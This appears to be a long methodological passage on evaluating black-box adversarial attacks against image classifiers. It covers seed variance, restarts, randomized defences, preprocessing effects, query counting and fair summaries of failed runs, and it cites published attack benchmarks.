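The standard deviations for single victim models range from 0.2 to 1.2 points, but estimates from three seeds would vary roughly this much even if the true standard deviation were the same for all. Combining the 44 estimates (eleven models in four settings) gives a typical value of 0.6 points, which is far more reliable than any single one. It also explains why the averages across models are so stable. If the variation between seeds is independent across the eleven models, the average should have a standard deviation of 0.6/√11, or about 0.2 points, and the reported values are 0.1 to 0.3.

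An experimenter with a small compute budget can also use this approach. Three seeds on one victim model are too few to estimate seed noise well, but pooling three seeds from each of eleven models gives a good estimate, as long as the noise is similar across models.

### Counting repeated runs as new images

Suppose an experimenter attacks 200 images with five seeds each and has 800 successes in 1,000 runs. If the runs were 1,000 independent trials, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. But runs on the same image tend to agree. If an image that falls to the attack once falls to it every time, the other four seeds add no information, and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points. In general it is

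√( 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 + 4ρ) / 1,000 ),

which gives 2.2 points for ρ = 0.5. Treating all runs as separate trials can therefore make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

The remedy is to average the five results for each image first. This gives 200 numbers between 0 and 1, and their standard deviation divided by √200 is the correct standard error if results for different images are independent. The experimenter doesn't need to estimate ρ.

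Counting repeated attacks on the same image as separate images is most tempting when none of them fail. *EvoBA* (2021), which introduces an attack that changes only a few pixels, ran it ten times on the same 200 CIFAR-10 images and had a success rate of 100% each time. These 2,000 successful attacks cover only 200 images, so the true failure rate on new images could be as high as 1.5%. Counting each attack as a separate image would wrongly lower this limit to 0.15%.

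The spread across seeds measures only part of a result's uncertainty. *EvoBA* reports an average of 178.3 queries, with a standard deviation of 4.9 across ten runs, and presents this as evidence that its attack is robust. All ten runs used the same images, so the standard deviation reflects only the change of seed. Zheng and colleagues found that results vary widely between single images, so the uncertainty for new images is probably larger.

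### Restarts keep the best run

If an experimenter runs an attack five times on each image, the average of the five results estimates how well a single run works. Keeping only the best result treats the runs as restarts, which measures what an attacker can achieve with five times the query budget.

An attack's success rate over several restarts can be much higher than its success rate in a single run. If an attack has a 30% chance of success in each run, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A paper that reports 83% for a new attack with five restarts and 30% for an old attack with one run could be describing two equally good attacks.

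This calculation assumes that every image has the same 30% chance. If the attack always succeeds on 30% of the images and never on the rest, the success rate is still 30% after five restarts. Real results lie between these extremes, so the benefit of restarts can't be calculated from the average success rate alone.

Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example using projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that starts at a random point and follows the gradient in small steps. They ran it with l2 limits on the defended MNIST network, where it performs poorly because the network's gradients are misleading. The table shows the network's robust accuracy under the attack.

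| l2 limit | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 restarts | PGD, 100 restarts | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

At a limit of 3.0, one run of PGD left 57.6% of the images correctly classified. If all images had been equally difficult, ten restarts would have left 0.576¹⁰, or 0.4%. They actually left 29.8%, which means many images resisted nearly every attempt. Accuracy after ten restarts was more than twice what it was after 100, so stopping at ten would have overstated the network's robustness. Restarts also can't fully make up for an unsuitable attack. One run of Square Attack did better than 100 runs of PGD at every limit.

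The queries of all restarts count towards the cost, including those of the runs that failed. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of success and a budget of 10,000 queries, a successful run takes 2,000 queries on average, and the attacker stops at the first success or after five runs. On average there are 1.94 failed runs and 0.83 successful ones per image, so the attack costs

1.94 × 10,000 + 0.83 × 2,000 ≈ 21,000 queries per image.

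A report that gave only the length of the successful run would put the query count at 2,000. To find out whether restarting is a good use of queries, the experimenter can compare five runs of 10,000 queries with one run of 50,000. Restarts should do better than the long run if the search tends to get stuck, and worse if it is merely slow.

An attacker can keep the best of five results for each image because the attacker can tell from the victim model's answers which run worked. Reporting the best overall average from ten repeats of the whole experiment has no such justification and only selects for luck. If the averages are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean. The standard deviation measured for Square Attack on the MNIST network was 1.4 points, so reporting the best of ten would lower the robust accuracy from 16.0% to about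 13.8% without any change to the attack.

### Setting the seeds and choosing the number of repeats

Many scripts set one random seed at the start and then attack the images in order. The result for each image then depends on how many random numbers the earlier images used. If someone removes an image, changes the batch size or spreads the work over several computers, all later runs change. It is better to give every run its own seed, computed from a master seed for the experiment, the image's identifier and the repeat number. Anyone can then reproduce a single run without repeating the others. Libraries such as NumPy can turn these three numbers into one well-mixed seed.

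The random choices that set up the experiment need their own seeds. If one random number generator picks the images, the target classes and the squares the attack perturbs, a new seed changes all of them, and the spread across repeats no longer measures any one source of randomness. The simplest solution is to save the images, target classes and starting points in one file and use it for every repeat. Giving two different attacks the same seed doesn't match their random choices, since each uses the random numbers for different purposes.

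To choose the number of repeats, the experimenter can first run a pilot with two repeats on a few hundred images that are not part of the final test. In the earlier example, the pilot gave s_image² = 0.122 and s_seed² = 0.06. With one repeat, a standard error of one percentage point requires 0.182/0.0001, or about 1,820 images and as many runs. With two repeats, it requires about 1,520 images but 3,040 runs. The second repeat saves 300 images but requires over 1,200 more runs, so it is worthwhile only if images are scarce.

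If only 1,000 images are available, the standard error is 1.35 points with one repeat, 1.23 with two and 1.16 with five. No number of seeds can reduce it below 1.1 points, so the experimenter can't achieve the target of one point.

For an attack that makes fresh random draws for every image, a sensible default is therefore to run the attack once on as many images as possible, and a second time on at least a few hundred of them to measure the seed noise. More runs are useful for studying individual images, for instance to find out whether the attack always struggles on an image or was only unlucky. If an attack has a 30% chance of success on an image, a single run will fail 70% of the time, but ten runs will all fail only 3% of the time.

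If an attack has a trained or otherwise shared component, the pilot should include at least three separately made versions of it. If the overall averages differ by more than expected from seed noise, the final experiment needs five or more repeats, each with a newly made component. Each repeat can use fewer images to save queries. With T runs in total, the variance is smallest at about R = √T × s_shared/s_image repeats, where s_shared is the spread due to the shared component and s_image is the spread between images. For 10,000 runs, with s_shared at 2 points and s_image at 40 points, the formula gives five repeats of 2,000 images.

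The experimenter should choose the seeds and the number of repeats before the final experiment starts. Adding repeats until the result looks good, or rerunning only the disappointing runs, favors lucky results, just as reporting only the best seed does.

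## When the victim model itself varies

The victim model can vary, as can the attack's random seed. Some defences add fresh noise to every query, so the same image can get two different labels. Retraining the same architecture produces a network with different weaknesses. Software may resize or compress an image before the network receives it, and the operator of an online service may replace the model during an experiment.

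### Defences that add noise

A query-based attack compares the model's answers to similar images, assuming that each answer is for the exact image submitted. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) identifies this assumption and breaks it by adding slight random noise to every input. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) uses Gaussian noise and finds that the protection depends on how large this noise is relative to the changes the attacker tries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) instead adds noise to the values that pass between the network's layers.

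Suppose the noise gives each measured margin a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and Square Attack proposes a square that reduces the true margin by 0.01. The measured margin then improves only 56% of the time. The attack also stores the lowest margin it has measured, so one reading that was low by chance can make it reject real improvements for a long time.

Noise can also produce false successes. If the model misclassifies an image independently with probability p on each query, the chance of at least one error in N queries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

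| Chance that one query misreads the unaltered image | At least one error in 100 queries | In 500 queries | In 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 91.8% |
| 1% | 63.4% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

If the victim model mislabels the source image 1% of the time, an attack that only resubmits that image 500 times will almost always get a wrong label. A single wrong label is therefore no evidence that the attack has found an adversarial example.

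Error rates of this size do occur. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested Qin and colleagues' defence on three ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly without it. The networks misclassified 1.4% to 2.6% of the unaltered images with the weaker noise setting and 2.5% to 4.3% with the stronger one.

As with restarts, the average error rate alone doesn't show how many images are affected. If the model misclassifies every image 2.6% of the time, 500 queries will produce an error on nearly all of them. The average would be the same if it misclassified 52 of the 1,000 images half of the time and the others never, but then only those 52 could produce an error. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, Square Attack stops once the measured margin falls below zero and may use up to 2,500 queries, so some of its successes against the noisy model may have been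 chance errors.

A decision-based attack can similarly report too little distortion. If the model misclassifies an image close to the source just once, the attack may accept that image as its new best result, even though the model usually classifies it correctly.

### Testing the final image again

To check whether a success is real, the experimenter submits the final image and the source image many more times, perhaps 100 each, and reports both error rates. These rates exclude the query that ended the run, which was selected for its wrong answer. If the model misclassifies the final image 60 times and the source image once, the attack has found an image that the model usually gets wrong, but if the counts are two and one, it has probably not found an adversarial image.

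The experimenter should decide before the test what counts as a success, for example more than 50 errors in 100 queries. Retesting 1,000 images takes 200,000 queries, which is 8% of the attack's own total if its limit is 2,500 queries per image.

For some attackers, however, one error is enough. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can easily resubmit the same image many times. If a random classifier is right about an image with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.9, only 35% of such images are classified correctly all ten times in ten attempts. Repetition doesn't help against a classifier that uses the same noise every time, because its answer for a given image never changes.

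Lucas and colleagues showed this with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the majority label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into separate predictions. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than a version with fixed noise, even when each prediction used 100 copies, the number the defence's inventors used.

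Voting removes most errors but not all. With two classes and 100 copies, the majority vote is wrong about once in 100,000 predictions when the error rate on single copies is 30%, but in 13% of predictions when that rate is 45%.

Whether a single error counts as a success depends on the claim being tested. The error rate on the final image is the right measure for a claim that an attack finds adversarial examples. For a claim that a persistent attacker can eventually cause an error, the experimenter can count single errors but should also report how often the unaltered image causes one in the same number of attempts. Subtracting that baseline from the attack's success rate gives the attack's contribution.

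Lucas and colleagues also recommend testing a non-random version of the defence, which is easier to evaluate. They fixed the noise in three defences and ran white-box attacks on them. For two, the results were nearly the same with fixed and fresh noise, provided that randomized smoothing used at least about five copies. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of its robustness comes from the denoising. Because fixing the noise still lowered accuracy by 21 points, a report should include results for both the fixed and original versions.

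Fu and colleagues compared a random and a fixed version of a defence against query-based attacks. The defence distorts the model's scores but never changes the top label, so an attack that produces a wrong label has really succeeded and needs no retest. One version chooses between two misleading margins at random, and the other uses a fixed rule. The team attacked both versions with four variants of Square Attack on three networks. The accuracies of the two versions differed by less than one percentage point in eleven of the twelve comparisons and by 2.1 points in the other. For this defence, experimenters could remove the randomness from their tests without changing the conclusions.

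The same approach works for language models that answer questions about images. These models often choose each word at random according to computed probabilities, so their answers to the same question can differ even when the image is unchanged. The experimenter should collect several answers for both the original and altered images, keep the sampling settings fixed and compare the error rates. Twenty answers per image are few. With eight errors on the altered image and one on the original, the 95% intervals for the error rates are 22–61% and 1–24%, which still overlap slightly.

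### Retrained copies of one architecture

Researchers often attack one network per architecture, with weights from a public library, so the result may be specific to those weights. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so two separately trained networks with the same architecture can have different decision boundaries even when their accuracies are similar.

Bose and colleagues accounted for variation between victim models in their transfer experiments by training ten copies of each of five architectures on CIFAR-10. Before any attack, the ResNet-18 copies misclassified 13.1% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points between copies. For VGG-16, the average was 11.2% and the standard deviation 0.9 points. When they submitted images altered using a single ResNet-18 to the copies, the standard deviation of the error rate ranged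 from 0.2 to 2.4 points, depending on the attack and the architecture, and was typically between 1 and 2 points.

The differences can be much larger. In another test, Bose and colleagues ran Square Attack on one MNIST network and submitted the resulting images once to each of the others. The error rate was 60.9 ± 10.3%, compared with 95.8 ± 1.9% for images from a white-box attack. A rate near 100% has less room to vary, which may explain part of the difference in spread. Neither figure measures how much Square Attack's success would vary if it attacked each network directly, because a direct attack can adapt to that network's outputs.

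For a claim about an architecture, the victim model's training is another source of random variation, and it affects the results for every image tested on the same trained copy. Suppose the success rate is about 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between copies. Attacking one copy with 1,000 images gives a standard error of 2.4 points. Attacking five copies with 200 different images each reduces it to 1.5 points with the same number of attack runs, though training the additional copies takes compute.

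Training several copies is particularly difficult for defended models. Bose and colleagues trained only one defended network per architecture because they lacked the resources to train more, so their results for those networks don't measure variation between copies. An experimenter in the same position should limit the claim to the networks tested. Several public networks with the same architecture are a useful substitute for retrained copies, although they may differ in training method as well as in random draws.

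### Preprocessing before the network

Most networks accept images of only one size, so a working system crops or resizes each image before classifying it, and may also have to decode a compressed file. Researchers often resize the image first and then attack the network directly, which may give much better results than attacking the whole system.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured the effect of preprocessing on attacks against a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the mean l2 distortion that untargeted HopSkipJump reached, measured on the image before preprocessing. They tuned the attack's settings for each case.

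| Preprocessing step | Attack that ignores the step | Attack adapted to the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round colours to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only about one pixel in 21. An attack that ignores this changes all the pixels, but most of the changes never reach the network. The adapted attack works on the small image and then alters only the pixels that the resizing keeps.

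Sitawarin and colleagues describe the increase as up to sevenfold, but part of it comes from measuring distortion on a larger image. If every pixel changes by the same amount, the l2 distortion grows in proportion to the image's side length, so going from 224 to 1,024 pixels multiplies it by 4.6. This accounts for the entire rise from 3.6 to 16.5, which means the average change per pixel is the same as without resizing. With bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels, the change per pixel is about 1.5 times as large. A report should therefore give the size of the image used to measure distortion. Image size probably can't explain the increases for rounding and JPEG compression, since neither step changes it.

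In targeted tests, the distortion levelled off after around 10,000 queries, and the attack that ignored preprocessing never matched the adapted one, even with more queries. Two experimenters using the same attack code and the same network can therefore get very different results if one alters the original photograph and the other alters the resized version.

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, which appeared at an ICLR workshop in 2025, describe three such mistakes in tests on local models:

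- The attack changes the network's raw input, although cloud services commonly receive JPEG files, whose compression can remove part of the change.
- The attack changes the image after resizing, which assumes that the attacker knows the network's input size and leaves far fewer pixels to search.
- The attack submits pixel values below 0 or above 255, which no ordinary image file can contain.

They find one or more of these problems in several widely used attacks, including Bandits, SimBA and Square Attack. The published Bandits code, for instance, doesn't limit pixel values to the valid range. Suppose a pixel has the value 250 and the l-infinity limit is 0.05, or 12.75 on the 0–255 scale. The attack can raise the value to 262.75 in a local test, but an image file allows at most 255, so less than half of the change remains.

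Wu and colleagues attacked local models and cloud interfaces using 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class. They set an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 queries. Square Attack and Bandits had clearly lower success rates against the cloud interfaces than against the local models. SimBA succeeded on about 5% of the images in both settings, but its local success rate was already too low to fall much further.

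Wu and colleagues attribute Square Attack's decline to the larger images, and Bandits' decline to resizing, which skips some pixels so that changing them has no effect on the output. However, the cloud tests introduced encoding, resizing and the requirement for valid pixel values together, so the results can't show how much each one matters. Adding them to a local model one at a time would show this. Wu and colleagues built an open-source service, DeepAPI, for experiments of this kind and don't identify a commercial service behind their results, so the results alone can't show how vulnerable any particular company's service is.

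Even saving an adversarial image can stop it from fooling the model. A decision-based attack may stop within 0.001 of the decision boundary, and most image files round each colour value to a whole number from 0 to 255. On a 224-by-224 image, this rounding causes a change of about 0.44 in the l2 norm. Most of this change runs along the boundary, but if the rounding errors are independent, the component perpendicular to it is typically about 0.0011, which is enough to return many final images to the correct label. The experimenter should save the final image in the format an attacker would submit, reload it, and check both its label and its distortion.

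### Rounding inside the computer

A network without any random component can still give slightly different scores for the same input. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics card adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images it processes together.

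The resulting differences are usually tiny and change the label only when the two highest scores are almost equal. Decision-based attacks search for such images. In a score-based attack, a tiny difference can determine whether the attack accepts a proposed change, and one different decision changes the rest of the search. Two runs with the same seed may then differ as much as two runs with different seeds.

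Someone who reruns an experiment on other hardware should therefore not expect identical query counts, and should instead compare any difference in the averages with the variation between seeds. Using the same batch size and software versions, and turning on the library's deterministic settings, makes an exact rerun more likely. The experimenter can also check how sensitive the results are by classifying the saved final images with two batch sizes and counting the labels that change.

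### Services that change without notice

An experimenter who queries a remote service may not even know what kind of model it uses. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports training a digit classifier through Google's prediction service. It suggests that the service used shallow techniques, which are simpler than deep networks, but the researchers had no means to verify this.

The model can also change during the experiment. Wu and colleagues give a typical response time of 0.5 to 2 seconds per query and a price of about $1 per 1,000 queries. Attacking 1,000 images with 1,000 queries each could therefore cost $1,000 and take between 6 and 23 days if the queries are sent one at a time. The same queries would take less than three hours on a local model that answers 100 per second. Querying different images in parallel shortens the experiment and leaves less time for the service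 to change.

If an experimenter runs an old attack in the first week and a new one in the third, an update to the victim model in between may make the new attack look better than it is. It is safer to run both attacks on each image at about the same time, alternating which goes first, so that an update affects both in much the same way. Alternating doesn't help if the service remembers earlier queries and responds differently to a series of similar images, because one attack may then affect the other's results. Separate accounts may reduce this problem, if the operator's terms allow them.

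To detect updates, the experimenter can submit a fixed set of ordinary images every day. If an update changes the labels of 1% of such images, a set of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one whose label changes. Comparing the full scores detects more updates, since a new model will rarely reproduce every digit.

To detect updates to a service that returns only labels, an experimenter needs images near the decision boundary. Sitawarin and colleagues identify a system's preprocessing with pairs of images that differ by one brightness step in a single pixel but get different labels. Finding a pair takes about 40 queries. The same pairs should also reveal updates, because even a slight shift of the boundary will probably put both images on the same side and change one of the labels. Querying each pair several times on the first day helps distinguish noise from updates, since labels that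 change from one minute to the next indicate noise.

Once the operator replaces a model, nobody can run a new attack against the old one. A published success rate on a live service is therefore a poor baseline for a new attack, and the experimenter has to rerun the older attack on the current model. Other researchers can still submit the saved final images to see whether they fool the current model, and they can recalculate the published results from the recorded answers. If they have the attack's code and seeds, they can also feed the recorded answers to the attack in order and check that it produces the same queries, without contacting the service.

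These checks require a record of every query. The record should contain the date and time, the model version if the service gives one, the image's identifier, and the raw answer with all the labels and digits returned. It should also include error messages, refused requests, repeated submissions, and the daily results for the reference images. Storing a million uncompressed 224-by-224 images would take about 150 gigabytes. If the attack's code can reconstruct its queries from the seed and the answers, the experimenter can instead store only the source, starting and final images and a checksum for each query. At one kilobyte per query, the rest of the record takes about one gigabyte for a million queries.

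## Counting queries and summarising runs that failed

One attack may appear to need half as many queries as another because the experimenter left some of its queries out of the count, or because it failed on the images that would have taken the most queries. Before comparing query counts, an experimenter has to decide which queries to count and how to treat runs that never succeed.

### What to count

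The most reliable place to count queries is the code that sends images to the victim model. The counter should go up by one for every image, whichever part of the attack submits it. Counting steps instead can give a very different number. SimBA tests up to two candidate images in each step, so its step count may be only half its query count. RamBoAttack's step count can exceed its query count, because its block search discards any proposal that isn't closer to the source image without submitting it. An attack's internal counters may not give the total either. In the pseudocode that Vo and colleagues give for RamBoAttack, the counter used to decide when to leave the gradient-estimating search is repeatedly reset to zero during the run.

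| What the attack submits | How to count it | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for a starting point, including rejected ones | All of them, towards the budget | The attack gets a free head start |
| Images on the line between the starting point and the source | One per halving | HopSkipJump looks about 10% cheaper at 1,000 queries and 3% cheaper at 25,000 |
| A batch of 100 images | 100 queries | The attack looks up to 100 times cheaper |
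| The same image again | Every submission, unless the program reuses a stored answer | An attack that averages ten noisy answers looks ten times cheaper |
| The image that confirms success | One query | An attack prepared on another network appears to need no queries |
| Images used to tune the attack on this victim model | A separate total | The attack seems to work well at the first attempt |

The experimenter's retests of the final images don't count towards the query budget, because an attacker wouldn't need them, but the paper should report them separately.

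The HopSkipJump percentages follow from its growing batches, which use about 838 queries in the first five rounds. The initial search for the boundary and the five returns to it add about 16 queries each, or 96 in total. After fifty rounds, the batches have used about 23,900 queries and the boundary searches about 820. (This ignores the queries that choose the length of each step.)

An attack that sends queries in batches can also exceed its budget. HopSkipJump has used about 930 queries after five rounds and nearly 1,200 after six. If the program checks a 1,000-query budget only between rounds, HopSkipJump gets almost a fifth more queries than an attack that stops at exactly 1,000. The code that calls the victim model should reject any query beyond the budget, and the experimenter should use the best result found within it.

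Two implementations of the same attack can use different numbers of queries if one of them resubmits images it has already queried. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) present a score-based attack that changes one pixel at a time. At each visit to a pixel, it submits all eight combinations of raising or lowering the red, green and blue values, and keeps the best if it improves on the current image. They count eight queries per visit, but their pseudocode also uses the current image's loss before and after each visit. A program that stores these losses needs no extra queries, while one that resubmits the image each time uses ten queries per visit. Over 2,500 visits, the first program uses about 20,000 queries and the second 25,000.

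The same paper lists an average of zero queries for three transfer attacks. Preparing an image on a surrogate network, which the attacker controls, takes no queries to the victim model, but the attacker needs one query to find out whether the image works. An attacker who prepares ten images and submits them one by one until one works may need ten queries.

Tuning can use far more queries than a single run. Before their targeted l2 test, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried several step sizes for SimBA, and the query count they report for it covers only the final runs. They point out that even a rough search for settings would take too many queries to be practical against an unknown model. An attack that works well with one setting on many networks therefore has an advantage that its query count doesn't show. Square Attack has this advantage on ImageNet. Against ResNet-50, its l-infinity version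 averaged fewer than 140 queries for every initial square size tested, from 1.25% to 40% of the image.

### Why the mean over successes misleads

A failed run has only a censored query count, so many papers leave it out of the average. This makes an attack appear to need fewer queries when it fails on difficult images.

Suppose an attack has a budget of 10,000 queries for each of 100 images. It succeeds on 60 images after 200 queries each and on another 30 after 5,000 each, and it fails on the last ten. Its mean over successes is 1,800 queries. If someone changes the program to stop after 1,000 queries per image, it succeeds on only 60 images, but its mean over successes falls to 200. The attack then appears to need one-ninth as many queries, even though the search hasn't improved.

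Averaging queries over successful runs only can make a real improvement look like a loss, because an attack that starts to succeed on harder images adds their large query counts to its average. Zheng and colleagues observe that most score-based attacks before 2022 failed to improve both the success rate and the number of queries. Part of this is to be expected if the averages cover only successes.

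The targeted l2 test by Andriushchenko and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They attacked Inception v3 on 200 images, with a limit of 60,000 queries per image. Their query statistics cover only successful attacks, and they note that the attacks in this test had different numbers of successes. One can include the failures by counting each as the full budget. If f is the failure rate, m the mean over successes and Q the budget, the result is

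budget-charged mean = (1 − f) × m + f × Q.

For Square Attack this gives 0.665 × 19,794 + 0.335 × 60,000 ≈ 33,300 queries, and for Bandits 0.755 × 20,489 + 0.245 × 60,000 ≈ 30,200.

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean over successes | Budget-charged mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 33.5% | 19,794 | 33,300 |
| Bandits | 24.5% | 20,489 | 30,200 |
| SimBA | 25.5% | 30,576 | 38,100 |

Square Attack has the lowest mean over successful runs, but Bandits has the lowest mean when failures are included. Bandits keeps the lowest mean as long as each failure counts as more than about 25,600 queries, well below the 60,000-query limit on each run that failed. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that Square Attack needs fewer queries than Bandits, but it doesn't prove the reverse either, because with only 200 images the gap of 3,100 queries could be due to chance.

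### Comparing only the images on which every attack succeeded

The same bias disadvantaged Square Attack in the untargeted l2 test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who corrected for it by recalculating the averages using only images on which all three attacks had succeeded. The table shows the effect for Square Attack and SimBA, and adds the budget-charged mean for the limit of 10,000 queries.

| Victim model | Attack | Failure rate | Mean over its own successes | Mean over shared successes | Budget-charged mean |
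|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 | 1,730 |
| Inception v3 | SimBA | 35.5% | 651 | 647 | 3,970 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 287 | 680 |
| ResNet-50 | SimBA | 12.7% | 582 | 563 | 1,780 |

On Inception v3, SimBA seems to need far fewer queries than Square Attack when each attack is averaged over its own successes. On the images where both attacks succeed, Square Attack needs little more than half as many as SimBA. SimBA's average barely changes because these images include most of its successes, while Square Attack's average falls because it no longer includes the difficult images that only Square Attack could handle.

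This correction makes the images comparable but restricts the result to easy ones. On Inception v3, the shared images can make up at most 64.5% of the test set, because SimBA failed on the rest. Adding a weaker attack to the comparison would shrink the shared set further and change the averages of all the others. The method also ignores failures, so an attack that fails on half of the images can still rank first. It can show which attack needs fewer queries on images that both can handle, but not which attack is better overall.

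### Four summaries that include the failures

The most complete summary is the success rate plotted against the number of queries. Let Tᵢ be the number of queries after which the attack first succeeds on image i, with Tᵢ infinite if it never does. Then

s(q) = (number of images with Tᵢ ≤ q) / n.

A failed run never adds to the curve, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent a query count for it. For a decision-based attack, Tᵢ is the query after which the distortion first falls to the chosen limit.

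The curves also show how an attack fails. In their l2 plots, Andriushchenko and colleagues show SimBA's success rate levelling off while those of Square Attack and Bandits keep rising. They explain that SimBA can't undo earlier changes and makes no more progress once it reaches the distortion limit. A larger query budget would therefore help the other two attacks but not SimBA, and a single average can't show this difference.

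A published median over successes gives one point on this curve. In the targeted test, Square Attack succeeded on 66.5% of the images, with a median of 15,946 queries over those successes, so it had succeeded on about 33% of the images by that point. Bandits has a higher median, 17,122, but it had succeeded on about 38% of the images by then. Because the two medians correspond to different success rates, the lower one doesn't show that Square Attack was faster.

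The budget-charged mean reduces the curve to one number. It equals the area above the curve up to the budget:

M(Q) = (1/n) × Σ min(Tᵢ, Q) = Σ [1 − s(q)], where q runs from 0 to Q − 1.

Counting every failed run as the full query budget gives a mean that reflects both how early runs succeed and how many eventually succeed. The full budget should be used even if the program stopped early. Otherwise, the attack that gives up after 1,000 queries in the earlier example would have a mean of 520, compared with 2,620 for the version that keeps trying. With failures counted as the full budget, the means are 4,120 and 2,620, so giving up early no longer improves the result. This mean is only a lower limit on the mean number of queries to success, and it depends on the budget, so it can't be compared between experiments with different budgets.

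The median over all images is the number of queries at which the curve reaches 50%. As long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images, the median doesn't depend on what a failure counts as. If it succeeds on fewer, the paper can report that the median is above the budget. Its weakness is that it ignores the harder half of the images. In the untargeted l-infinity test on Inception v3, one rival based on evolution strategies had a median of 20 queries, compared with 24 for Square Attack, but its mean was 424 against 197. (These figures cover only successes, but both failure rates were below 3%.)

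The last summary is the expected number of queries per success:

E = (queries used in all runs, including failed ones) / (number of successes).

COCO, a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms, calls the same ratio the expected running time. It gives the average number of queries an attacker needs for each adversarial example. If every failed run in the targeted l2 test used all 60,000 queries, the figures are about 40,000 for Bandits, 50,000 for Square Attack and 51,000 for SimBA. SimBA's figure may be too high, because an attacker could stop a run early if it has reached the distortion limit and can't progress.

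The ratio also predicts how many queries it takes to repeat an attack until it works, but only if every new run has the same chance of success. That assumption is reasonable in COCO, where the runs cover one test function or close variants of it. Images differ much more, as the PGD restart results showed.

For the same reason, an attack can lower its ratio by stopping early. In the earlier example, the full attack uses 262,000 queries for 90 successes, or about 2,900 each, while the version that stops after 1,000 uses 52,000 for 60 successes, or about 870 each. The second version is better for an attacker who has thousands of images and can use any of them, but the first is better for one who needs a particular image misclassified. A paper that reports the expected queries per success should therefore state which kind of attacker it assumes.

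### When a table doesn't explain its average

A reader can't convert one summary of query counts into another without knowing how the average counts failed runs. *GreedyPixel* compares several attacks on ResNet-50 with a limit of 20,000 queries. GFCS, an older attack that, like GreedyPixel, combines a surrogate network with queries, has a success rate of 42.2% and an average of 12,217 queries, while GreedyPixel has a success rate of 60.0% and an average of 13,152. The paper's description of its measures doesn't mention failed runs, so these averages may or may not include them.

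| | GFCS | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-charged mean, if the published average includes failures | 12,217 | 13,152 |
| Budget-charged mean, if it covers only successes | 16,700 | 15,900 |

GFCS has the lower mean if the reported averages count each failed run as 20,000 queries, and GreedyPixel has the lower mean if they cover only successful runs. Another row of results suggests that failed runs are included. On CIFAR-10, the SQBA attack succeeded on 13.0% of the images and averaged 17,418 queries. If each failed run counted as 20,000, the 87% that failed would contribute 17,400 to that average. It would be a remarkable coincidence for the two numbers to be so close if the average covered only successes.

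SQBA failed on 78.4% of the ImageNet images. If every failed run were counted at the full query limit, the failures alone would contribute 15,680 queries to the average, but the published average is only 15,538. Wang and colleagues therefore probably counted the queries that failed runs actually used, some of which stopped slightly below the limit.

If the averages do include failures, successful runs took only about 1,600 queries on average for GFCS and about 8,600 for GreedyPixel. GFCS is thus faster when it succeeds, but GreedyPixel succeeds on more images. GFCS has the lower mean when each failure is counted at the full query budget. GreedyPixel needs fewer queries per success when the total includes queries from failed runs, at about 21,900 compared with 29,000. Both measures are valid, and the two methods' curves of success rate against queries would show the whole difference.

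The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is easier to interpret, at least in its test on five subsets of images. They averaged the query count, defined as a number between zero and the budget, over all 1,000 images in each subset. They must therefore have assigned a count to images on which the attack failed, presumably the full budget.

### How the budget changes the ranking

Two success curves can cross. Sign-OPT and Guessing Smart, for example, ranked differently at 4,000 queries than at 30,000. If a paper reports only one budget in such a case, the choice of budget determines which attack looks better. Before the final experiment, experimenters should choose several budgets spaced by a constant factor, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

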